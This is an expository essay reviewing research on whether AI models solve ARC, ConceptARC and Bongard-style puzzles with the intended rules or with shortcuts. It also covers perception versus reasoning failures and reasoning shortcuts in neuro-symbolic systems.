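Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test inputs to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the output grid and the rule in words. With the grids as text, a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right on its first attempt, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. People got 73% right on their first attempt, so o3 appears slightly better than the average person.

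The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but doesn't use the intended concept. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations, although it can produce the right output for the test input by luck. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed doubtful cases. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of researchers agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

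Among o3's correct grids, 20.9% came with an unintended rule and 6.3% with an incorrect one, about 27% in total. The total was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

These percentages leave out the models' incorrect grids, which often came from unintended rules too. The counts below show how often each class of rule led to a correct grid. They follow from the percentages that Beger and colleagues give for correct and incorrect grids.

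| Model | Intended rules | Correct grid | Unintended rules | Correct grid | Incorrect rules | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 96% | 137 | 55% | 65 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 95% | 105 | 54% | 147 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 77% | 70 | 36% | 102 | 24% |

When o3 stated the intended rule, it nearly always produced the right grid, but it was right only a little more than half the time when it stated an unintended rule, even though that rule fitted every demonstration. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a strategy isn't defective just because people wouldn't use it. Many of these strategies were defective, though, because they failed on the next grid.

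Beger and colleagues found that o3's rule matched its own output in 98.1% of cases. Most of its wrong grids therefore came from applying the wrong rule accurately, not from misapplying a good one. This holds even if models use unintended rules mainly on hard tasks, where they would make more mistakes anyway.

### How a colour code can pick the right shapes

In the task where the solver removes the top and bottom objects, the three models each gave a different class of rule. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini gave an unintended rule, which sorts the shapes by size and then by colour code and removes the first two. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit every demonstration.

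A simplified example shows how Gemini's rule can fit a demonstration. Four shapes of equal size are, from top to bottom, blue (code 1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule removes blue and red. Because the sizes are tied, Gemini's rule sorts the shapes by code (1, 2, 3, 4), and it also removes blue and red.

If the shapes in the test input are yellow, blue, red and green from top to bottom, the intended rule removes yellow and green. Gemini's rule still removes blue and red, so it keeps the two shapes it should have removed.

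If the designers choose the colours at random, the top and bottom shapes have the two lowest codes one time in six. A rule like Gemini's would therefore fit two such demonstrations by luck one time in 36. Any single rule is unlikely to fit this way, but a model can consider dozens, such as starting with the largest shape or the highest code, and one of those rules will often fit when there are only a few demonstrations.

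In another task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest number code. Both rules give green for a row of red (2), green (3) and yellow (4). If the order is yellow, red, green, the middle colour is red, but Claude's rule still gives green. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer on the test input.

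### Shortcuts that don't depend on the digits

For a task with overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the pile by its low density, the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This makes some sense because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. But the rule can fail, since a thin cross has a low density wherever it lies in the pile. Beger and colleagues report that the rule would work on all three of the task's test inputs, so adding more inputs of the same kind might not reveal the flaw.

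Some tasks have few plausible answers. In one about horizontal and vertical shapes, the output apparently needs a cyan line either along the top or down the right side. o3 proposed a rule that ignored the direction of the shapes, and such a rule would still be right about half the time. This is much like guessing between the last two remaining options in a matrix puzzle, even though ARC has no answer options.

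Other cases are harder to classify. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as an unintended rule because it depends on neighbouring cells instead of whole objects. Yet a connection to the edge is a sound mathematical test for being outside a closed shape. Gemini applied it to one cell at a time, however, so a solid 3×3 magenta block outside the shape would lose its outer cells but keep the one in the centre.

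Unintended rules were most common for concepts that were hard to express in terms of cells. With text input, they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations for overlapping shapes and 52% for cleaning up, compared with an average of 30% across the concepts.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The 7% figure for people is uncertain. People described their rules only after producing a correct grid, so nothing is known about the rules behind their mistakes. Even for correct grids, 19% of the descriptions were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the figure to 9%. If all of them came from unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, since people who write a vague description often know what they did, but the true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than 20 points.

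People saw coloured pictures, while the models saw rows of digits. People given the digits might have noticed patterns in them too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that the shortcuts matter either way, because companies and researchers have used scores on the same digits to argue that models reason like humans.

The difference in format matters more when comparing how often people and models used certain words. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" and "line", while the models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value". A solver given a table of numbers might well describe rows and values even if it has understood the objects in the picture.

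One result suggests that the digits are not the whole explanation. When o3 received the puzzles as images, about 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules. But this didn't remove the digits completely, because o3 still had to write its answer as digits and could use Python to turn the image into a table of numbers.

A model's rule can also change from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test inputs. The overall share of each class of rule stayed about the same, but a model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. Gemini's colour-code rule is therefore something it sometimes did, not a fixed method for that task.

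Finally, a written rule may not describe how the model found its answer. The close match between rules and grids is good evidence that they are related, but a model could produce a grid first and then write a rule that fits it.

### Text and images

All three models did far worse with images than with text. The table shows the results with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The last column gives the share of all 480 test inputs for which the model stated the intended rule when given the image.

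| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, image | Intended rules, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On images, Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid, so its score greatly understates how often it found the intended rule. Perception errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid, explain much of the gap. Without Python, o3 could not use image-processing software to read the picture, so it got only 5.6% of the grids right.

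With text, accuracy also depends on how much the model has to write, so the score for a concept reflects the size of its output grids as well as the concept's difficulty. With the table's settings, o3 scored 80% on counting tasks, where the answer is often a single short row, and people scored 61% at their first attempt. On cleaning-up tasks, where the solver has to reproduce nearly the whole grid, o3 scored 47% and people 89%.

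### Replacing the digits

Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with symbols in place of digits on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

| Tasks | Digits, first run | Symbols, first run | Digits, second run | Symbols, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost fewer points on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but a larger share of its original score. It lost 25% of its correct answers in the first run and 43% in the second, compared with 17% to 18% on ARC-AGI-1.

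Part of the drop may come from familiarity with the tasks. According to *PotARCin*, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and other leading models probably had similar exposure. A model that has practised on thousands of grids written in digits would be better at reading digits, even if it never used their order as a clue.

Shuffling the digits among the colours would help to show whether the score dropped because the symbols were unfamiliar or because the model had memorised the original grids. The characters would stay familiar, but a grid memorised from training would look different. If the score did not drop after shuffling, the unfamiliar symbols would be the more likely cause. Neither shuffling the digits nor replacing them with symbols would affect a shortcut such as Claude's density rule, which works with any set of labels.

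### Using one rule in five ways

Classifying rules by hand takes a lot of work. The researchers behind *PotARCin*, three of whom also worked on the rule study, instead check automatically whether a model can use a rule for more than filling in one grid. For each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks, the model has to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five input-output pairs follow it
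- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- find an input that would produce a given output

Five models from 2026 scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary version of the tasks, but they passed all five of the new tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored similarly on the ordinary version, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of tasks and Claude on 38%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five more often than their separate scores would predict if the tests were independent, because a task that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

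To find out whether the variety of tests mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repetitions of a single type of test. Variety helped, but most of these failures seem to come from ordinary unreliability, which repetition also reveals.

*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict their own correct programs. When the program was correct but the model's answer on another test was wrong, the two disagreed 79% of the time. A high figure is expected, since a correct program must disagree with almost any wrong answer. The models took each test in a new conversation, so they had to infer the rule again. A model could have inferred the intended rule when it wrote the program and an unintended one when it judged the pairs.

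Most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, and more effort might have narrowed the gap.

### Ten test inputs per task

A rule that works by luck on one test input should eventually fail if it is tested on enough inputs. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new tasks for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, along with as many examples of each task as they need. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks per concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

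The program builds a task from three parts. A layout places the objects, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots around and inside it. A selector picks out some of the objects, such as those inside the rectangle. An action changes them, for example by turning them green. Changing the selector from "inside the rectangle" to "above the rectangle" turns a task about inside and outside into one about above and below.

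The researchers reviewed all 1,600 tasks and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. They then asked another person to name the concept behind each task, and that person chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

Of eight open-weight language models tested, the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one of each task's ten test inputs on 93.2% of tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. With only one test input per task, the model would get credit for many tasks that it could solve for only some inputs.

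The model may have used the right rule on some of the other 77% of tasks, because ten correct grids in a row are hard to produce even with the right rule. A solver that knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. With a 4% chance, the rate at which o3 slipped when using intended rules on the original ConceptARC, it would get all ten right 66% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' rules, so their results don't distinguish slips from shortcuts.

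The tasks themselves were mostly solvable. On 68.9% of them, at least one of the models solved each of the ten inputs.

Another experiment supports the idea that too few examples lead to partial rules. The researchers trained VARC, a small network designed for ARC, on the three demonstrations of every task. It got 17.6% of the test inputs right, and it solved all ten test inputs on 2% of tasks. When they trained it on 24 examples per task, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. The improvement shows that the network could learn many of the rules when the examples left less room for alternatives. It doesn't prove that the first version had learned shortcuts, because more examples help almost any learner.

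Accuracy also varied between concepts. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the tasks about the center, but only 40% of those about order, 36% of those about same and different, and 33% of those about counting. Counting is probably harder here than in ConceptARC because the model has to draw the count as coloured bars or stripes over the input grid rather than in a separate row.

### What the models represent

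Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations to see which tasks they represent in similar ways. They took each task's representation just after the model had read all three demonstrations. They then compared each task with two others, one with the same action and one with a different action, and checked whether the task with the same action was closer, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

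In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the task with the same action was closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the same concept, 62.5% for the same layout and 57.7% for the same selector. The model therefore groups tasks more by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring them, than by ConceptARC's concepts.

Tasks with the same action might simply look alike, so the researchers compared only tasks with the same type of layout and similar visual features, such as the number of cells of each colour and the number of cells that change. The figure fell only to 71.6%. The visual features alone gave 60%, so the model's representation contains information about actions that these features do not explain.

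The low figure for selectors fits the example in which Gemini removed two shapes, the right action, but chose them by colour code. A model that represents "remove" better than "the top and bottom objects" might make this mistake. The link is speculative, since the representations come from another model and the selectors might be stored in a way this measure doesn't detect. Mondorf and colleagues also did not test whether changing the representations changed the answers, so the model may not use this grouping when it solves a task.

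### Current scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. Beger and colleagues classified the rules of models from 2025, and Mondorf and colleagues used open-weight models. Neither study shows how often the leading models of late 2026 rely on unintended rules.

Scores have risen quickly on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the original. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on its private tasks scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training.

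A score that high limits how much a program can rely on rules that often fail. If its unintended rules failed 45% of the time, as o3's did, they could account for at most about a fifth of its answers. Allowing two attempts per task, as ARC scoring commonly does, would raise this limit. The limit also doesn't apply to an unintended rule that nearly always works. Keeping the tasks private prevents a program from memorising the answers, but it doesn't show which rule the program used.

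ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the software that preserves reasoning.

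The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from what the software let it remember, so the lower score understates how well it could work out the games. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Researchers could compare those rules with the designers' rules, as Beger and colleagues did for grid puzzles, and then change a game so that the two sets of rules predict different outcomes.

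## When failure comes from seeing and not from reasoning

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Gemini, for example, stated the intended rules of ConceptARC puzzles but produced the wrong grids. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that perception errors are the main reason vision-language models do worse than people on such puzzles. They point out that people find the same puzzles much harder when shown as rows of digits, because the objects are no longer visible at a glance.

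### Describing each picture separately

Wang and colleagues gave models the same puzzles in two ways. In the ordinary version, the model answers directly from the pictures. In the two-stage version, a model first describes each picture in words, following a prompt to look for things like objects, colours and shapes. A model then gets the whole puzzle, with each description next to its picture, and solves it.

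The describer gets each grid in a separate request, so it never sees two together. If it saw a "before" grid next to its "after" grid, it might write that the green block had made a quarter turn, which would give away the rule. With one grid at a time, it can only report where the green block is and what it looks like, and the comparison happens in the second stage.

The researchers used three datasets. Mini-ARC is a simplified ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In ACRE, six demonstrations show groups of objects and whether a pink board lights up. The solver then predicts whether other groups would light it, or answers that there is too little evidence to tell. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two sets of line drawings, only one of which fits a hidden concept, and decides which set a new drawing belongs to.

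| Dataset | Model | Pictures only | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzle, so it could evidently get more out of the pictures than it used when answering directly. Weng (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, likewise found that models with weak visual reasoning improved markedly when they reasoned over their own captions. But GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC tasks. The ACRE result may also be less impressive than it looks, because guessing among the three answers would get 33% if the researchers scored each prediction separately.

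A second test on ACRE gave much stronger results. LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the problems when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, compared with 93.0% for GPT-4o working alone from the pictures. Better descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models, so LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning once it had a reliable account of the pictures. However, ACRE is the easiest of the three datasets to put into words, because a list of objects and the state of the board covers nearly everything that matters. Wang and colleagues did not try this pairing on the other two.

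### Where the errors began

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to find out where it went wrong. They divided each task into four steps: seeing the demonstrations, working out the rule, seeing the test picture, and applying the rule. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. The table groups the two seeing steps as perception and the other two as reasoning.

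| Dataset and version | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, with descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues report that about 80% of failures came from perception errors. The share was 86% without descriptions and 65% with them.

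Assigning each failure to its first error makes reasoning look better than it is. If a model misreads the demonstrations, the failure counts as a perception error even if the model couldn't have found the rule anyway. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perception errors by 15 but added only seven correct answers, because reasoning errors rose by eight. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell by 19 and correct answers rose by 11. So although 80% of failures began with a perception error, better vision would prevent only some of them.

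*Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models perfect human-written captions for the diagrams in physics problems. With these captions, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from 61% of the failures that perception errors had caused, but Llama 4 Maverick recovered from only 7%.

### How much a description already does

A model's own descriptions may improve its results without improving its perception, because writing them gives the model more computation and it may reason better over words than over pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that any improvement must come from better perception, since the reasoning is no easier than before. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) ran a similar experiment and acknowledge that the model may reason better over words.

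A description can also do some of the abstraction. Someone who writes "a green L-shape in the top left corner" has already grouped cells into an object, ignored the background and named a shape. This narrows the search for a rule, even though the description doesn't compare pictures. If every description gives colour, shape and position, the reasoner will naturally look for a rule about one of those.

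Help with grouping the input into objects is probably not the whole explanation. o3 stated the intended rules of ConceptARC puzzles more often when it was given tables of digits than when it was given images, even though the digits aren't grouped into objects.

Describing pictures separately can also make a puzzle harder. *BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows a shape that counts as having four straight lines in one problem and six in another. The number depends on whether a line continues through a crossing or ends there, and only the other drawings in the problem show which reading is right. A describer who sees only that shape has to guess or give both counts.

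*Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023), a benchmark of similar problems made from photographs, takes this argument further. Its designers say that no system that separates perception from reasoning can do well on it, however powerful its parts, because no description can include everything in a detailed photograph. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the pictures in the second stage. But the reasoner can then look at them again, so the second stage doesn't test reasoning alone.

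### Bongard problems

Bongard-LOGO and Bongard-OpenWorld descend from 100 puzzles by the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, which appeared in English in 1970 in his book *Pattern Recognition*. Each puzzle has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver has to say what separates them, without answer options to compare or a grid to fill in. In one puzzle, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. In another, the spirals on the two sides turn in opposite directions.

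The hard part is often knowing which features of a drawing matter. An equilateral triangle might be included because it is a triangle or because it is convex, and the solver can tell which only by looking at the other drawings. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2024) therefore tested two kinds of description. The model described either each drawing separately or the difference between a left drawing and a right one. The second method gives the model some context but moves part of the reasoning into the description.

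Bongard's 100 puzzles are too few to train a network, so Nie and colleagues generated 12,000 with a program that moves a virtual pen along lines and arcs. These strokes can be plain, zigzag or made of small shapes. The concept is a particular sequence of strokes in 3,600 problems, one or two named shapes in 4,000, and an abstract property such as symmetry in 4,400. To make scoring easy, the solver sorts new drawings into two groups instead of stating the rule, so guessing is right half the time.

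The four test sets contain longer stroke sequences, new pairs of shapes, new pairs of properties, and one property that never appears in training (having eight straight lines). The best of eight networks scored between 64% and 73% on them. People who followed the instructions carefully scored between 91% and 99%. A version of WReN, the network designed for PGM's matrix puzzles, scored 79% on its training problems but no more than 54% on any test set.

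### Naming a rule and recognizing it

Vision-language models can attempt the original task because they can answer in words. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on Bongard's 100 problems, three times each. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31 and GPT-4o 25. Twenty people attempted 99 of the problems, and the best solved 68. The average person solved about 47, according to *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026).

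Wüst and colleagues then told the models the rule and asked which side each of the 12 drawings belonged to. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but sorted all 12 correctly in only 30 problems. The problems a model could sort were often not the ones it had solved, because it could not apply some of the rules it had named and could perfectly apply others it had failed to name.

The count of 30 makes the models look worse at recognition than they are, because a model fails if it gets even one of 12 drawings wrong. Langenfeld and colleagues scored drawings individually and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the rule and ten labelled drawings, classified 83.5% of the remaining ones correctly. The 16.5% error rate is still high for drawings this simple.

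In a third task, the models listed rules that might be correct. The list from o1 included the right rule for 72 of the 100 problems, but o1 had solved only 44 in at least two of its three attempts. So in many of its failures, o1 could generate the right rule but did not choose it. Choosing the right rule requires checking each candidate against the drawings, and a model that misreads one drawing may reject the right rule.

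Langenfeld and colleagues made the checking more precise. Their system has a model propose 12 rules and write short programs that test them by measuring the drawings. For example, a program can separate elongated shapes from compact ones by calculating how elongated each shape is and finding the cutoff that best divides the two sides. If no program works well enough, the model judges the drawings itself. With this system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 of 99 problems instead of 44. Some of the gain may come from considering 12 rules instead of one, but the programs also helped when the model already knew the rule. On spatial rules, accuracy in sorting drawings rose from 74.4% to 81.5%.

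Memorization could also explain why a model can name a rule it cannot apply. The puzzles are more than 50 years old, and their solutions are online. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorization by swapping the two sides. Claude's accuracy in sorting drawings hardly changed (83.8%, compared with 83.5%), so it was not simply recalling which side each drawing belonged to. But Claude was given the rule in both versions, so the test doesn't show whether it names rules from memory.

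### Picking the rule from a list

Answer options can hide how hard it is to name a rule. When Wüst and colleagues listed the rules of all 100 problems and asked the models to choose, o1 got 57 right and GPT-4o got 23, slightly fewer than GPT-4o had solved without the list. With only ten options, o1 got 91 right and GPT-4o got 68. The drawings were the same, so most of this improvement must come from having fewer wrong rules to reject.

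*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) found a similar pattern with realistic pictures. Its 5,400 problems express Bongard's abstract concepts through everyday scenes, so "vertical" might be a tree, a building or a standing person. The researchers started from 54 problems that Małkiński and colleagues had made from photographs. One model described the photographs and wrote variations on the descriptions, another generated new pictures from those variations, and people discarded the 30% that did not show the concept properly.

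The best model, InternVL2.5, chose the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from 16. But when it had to decide which side a new picture belonged to, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and none of the other three models did better. A model can reject a concept plainly unrelated to the pictures without identifying exactly what separates the two sides.

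Captions helped a little here too. When the models worked from InternVL2.5's descriptions instead of the pictures, their accuracy rose to between 51% and 58%. On a version with more varied pictures, InternVL2.5 improved from 55% to 67%. These pictures may be unusually easy to caption, because each was made from a sentence expressing the concept.

The gap between choosing and naming remains in a newer model. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated 108,797 problems in Bongard's format and tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on two sets without training it on them. One set uses 62 basic rules and some combinations of them, and the other uses 24 further combinations.

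| Task for GPT-6-Sol | First set | Further combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule from options | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| State the rule in words | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Write a program that draws scenes obeying a given rule | 85.4% | 83.4% |

The last row shows that the model usually understands these rules when someone states them but has difficulty getting them from the pictures. The combinations may be easier to choose and harder to state because someone who notices only one condition, such as one side having more outlined shapes than filled ones, may be able to pick the right option, but a full answer must include both.

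The figures for stated rules are less certain than the others because a small language model graded the answers. Its grades matched human grades on 94% of 400 samples. But if 95% of the answers are wrong, a grader that rejects every answer would also match human grades about 95% of the time. The check could therefore have failed to show that the grader was too strict.

### Telling the causes apart

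A benchmark has to record more than the final answer to separate failures of seeing from failures of reasoning. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe a puzzle and then solve it in the same response. They used 209 puzzles made from realistic pictures, each with a reference description that people had checked to make sure it didn't reveal the rule or the answer. GPT-5.2 compared the models' descriptions with the reference descriptions and agreed with human graders 93% of the time. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

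| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% |

A faulty description usually meant a wrong answer for the three older models, but it made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These two probably saw more than they wrote down, or made mistakes about details that didn't matter. They may also have worked out the answer before writing the description, so their descriptions are a poor measure of what they saw.

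A better test would ask the model about the details the rule depends on, mixed with questions about irrelevant ones so that the choice of questions doesn't reveal the rule. The researcher would then give the model a verified description of the puzzle and see whether its answer changed. If the model gets the details wrong but solves the puzzle with the description, the original failure was probably a perception error. If it gets the details right and still fails with the description, the problem is probably reasoning.

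Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did the second part of this with the three older models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on picture sequences rose from 38.3% to 66.7% when it received the checked descriptions, so many of its failures there probably began with perception. GPT-4o gained 2 to 6 points on each type of puzzle but still got 10% to 17% wrong.

Neither measurement detects a shortcut, because a model can see every detail correctly and still rely on the wrong one. One of Bongard's problems shows a small circle near a notch in a larger shape, and the answer depends on which side of the notch the circle is on. Wüst and colleagues found that models' answers instead followed the circle's position in the whole picture, much as the models in the CLEVR example looked in one half of the scene. The models tested on Bongard's problem may have learned to use absolute position, or they may have fallen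 back on it because they couldn't make out the notch.

Asking the models to point out the notch would help separate these explanations. To confirm the shortcut, a researcher could move the whole shape and its circle to the other half of the picture. The right answer would stay the same, but a model that relied on absolute position would change its answer.

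## Correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

Neuro-symbolic systems use separate parts for perception and reasoning. A neural network identifies the concepts in an image, such as the colours and shapes of the objects, and a logical rule derives the answer from them. NS-VQA, which failed on parts of CLOSURE because it generated the wrong programs, has this kind of design. In the simplest systems, the designers write one correct rule in advance and train only the network.

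These systems can still give right answers for the wrong reasons. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so researchers usually train them on images labelled only with the final answer. Training then corrects the network only when that answer is wrong, so the network can learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still answer correctly.

### What the network learns from

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving task to explain the problem. The network receives a picture from a car's camera and estimates how likely it is to contain a pedestrian and a red light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.

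DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this type, calculates the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*),

where *x* is the image, *y* is the answer, and the sum covers every combination *c* from which the rule derives *y*. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the system treats the two as independent. "Go" requires that neither is present, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and "stop" gets the remaining 0.92. If the right answer is "stop", training pushes 0.92 towards 1. Raising either concept's probability will do this, even if the picture contains only the other.

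Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition of the resulting failure. Let *L*(θ) be the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the training images when the network has weights θ. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

*L*(θ) = max *L*(θ′) and *p*(*c* | *x*) ≠ *q*(*c* | *x*),

where the maximum covers all possible weights θ′, and *q* gives the true concepts. In other words, the network fits the training labels as well as it possibly could, but its concepts differ from the true ones. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, which more training could correct.

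A model with a reasoning shortcut applies the intended rule to the wrong concepts, whereas the shortcuts described in earlier sections let a model get right answers without the intended rule.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The table shows all four possible scenes.

| True scene | Right answer | What the network reports | Answer from the rule |
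|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Stop |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Both | Stop |

If a driving system confuses pedestrians with red lights but still stops correctly for both, a larger test set would not reveal the mistake, because every answer is right. The mistake would appear in the system's explanations, which would give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian.

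The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with a different rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. With the swapped concepts, it would drive on when pedestrians were in the road.

### Digits that sum to 3

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with the digits 0 to 3. Each training example shows two digits and gives their sum, which is always 3, so 0 appears only with 3 and 1 only with 2. Assume the same network reads each digit separately and never gives two different digits the same value.

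A network that reads each digit *d* as 3 − *d* fits all the training data. If two digits *a* and *b* sum to 3, the network's readings sum to

(3 − *a*) + (3 − *b*) = 6 − 3 = 3.

Eight readings fit. The network can read 0 as any of the four values, which determines its reading of 3. It can then read 1 as either of the two remaining values, which determines its reading of 2. One of the eight readings is correct, and the other seven are reasoning shortcuts.

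Adding a training example that shows two 1s and gives the sum as 2 rules out the reversed reading, which would make the sum 4. The network must now read 1 correctly, and therefore 2 as well. It can still swap 0 and 3, which appear only with each other, but another example, such as 0 + 1 = 1, would rule that out too.

Labelling individual digits also works. Takemura and colleagues show that two labels are enough here. Labelling the 0 leaves two of the eight readings, and then also labelling the 1 leaves only the correct one. In general, if *m* readings fit and there are *r* possible values, identifying the right reading takes at least log *m* / log *r* labels, rounded up. With eight readings and four values, the minimum is two.

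### When labels can identify the concepts

Shortcuts are possible whenever the rule derives the same answer from different concepts. To count them, let β be the rule and let α be a remapping, which replaces each true combination of concepts *g* with the one the network reports. The network fits the labels if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every combination *g* in the training data. Any remapping that meets this condition is a reasoning shortcut, except the one that leaves everything unchanged.

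Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count the ways a network can remap concepts and still answer correctly when the training data include every combination of them. If *n* combinations lead to the same answer, the network can replace each with any of the *n*, which gives *n*ⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers. In the driving task, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings fit the data, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In one of these shortcuts, the network reports a red light and nothing else whenever the car has to stop.

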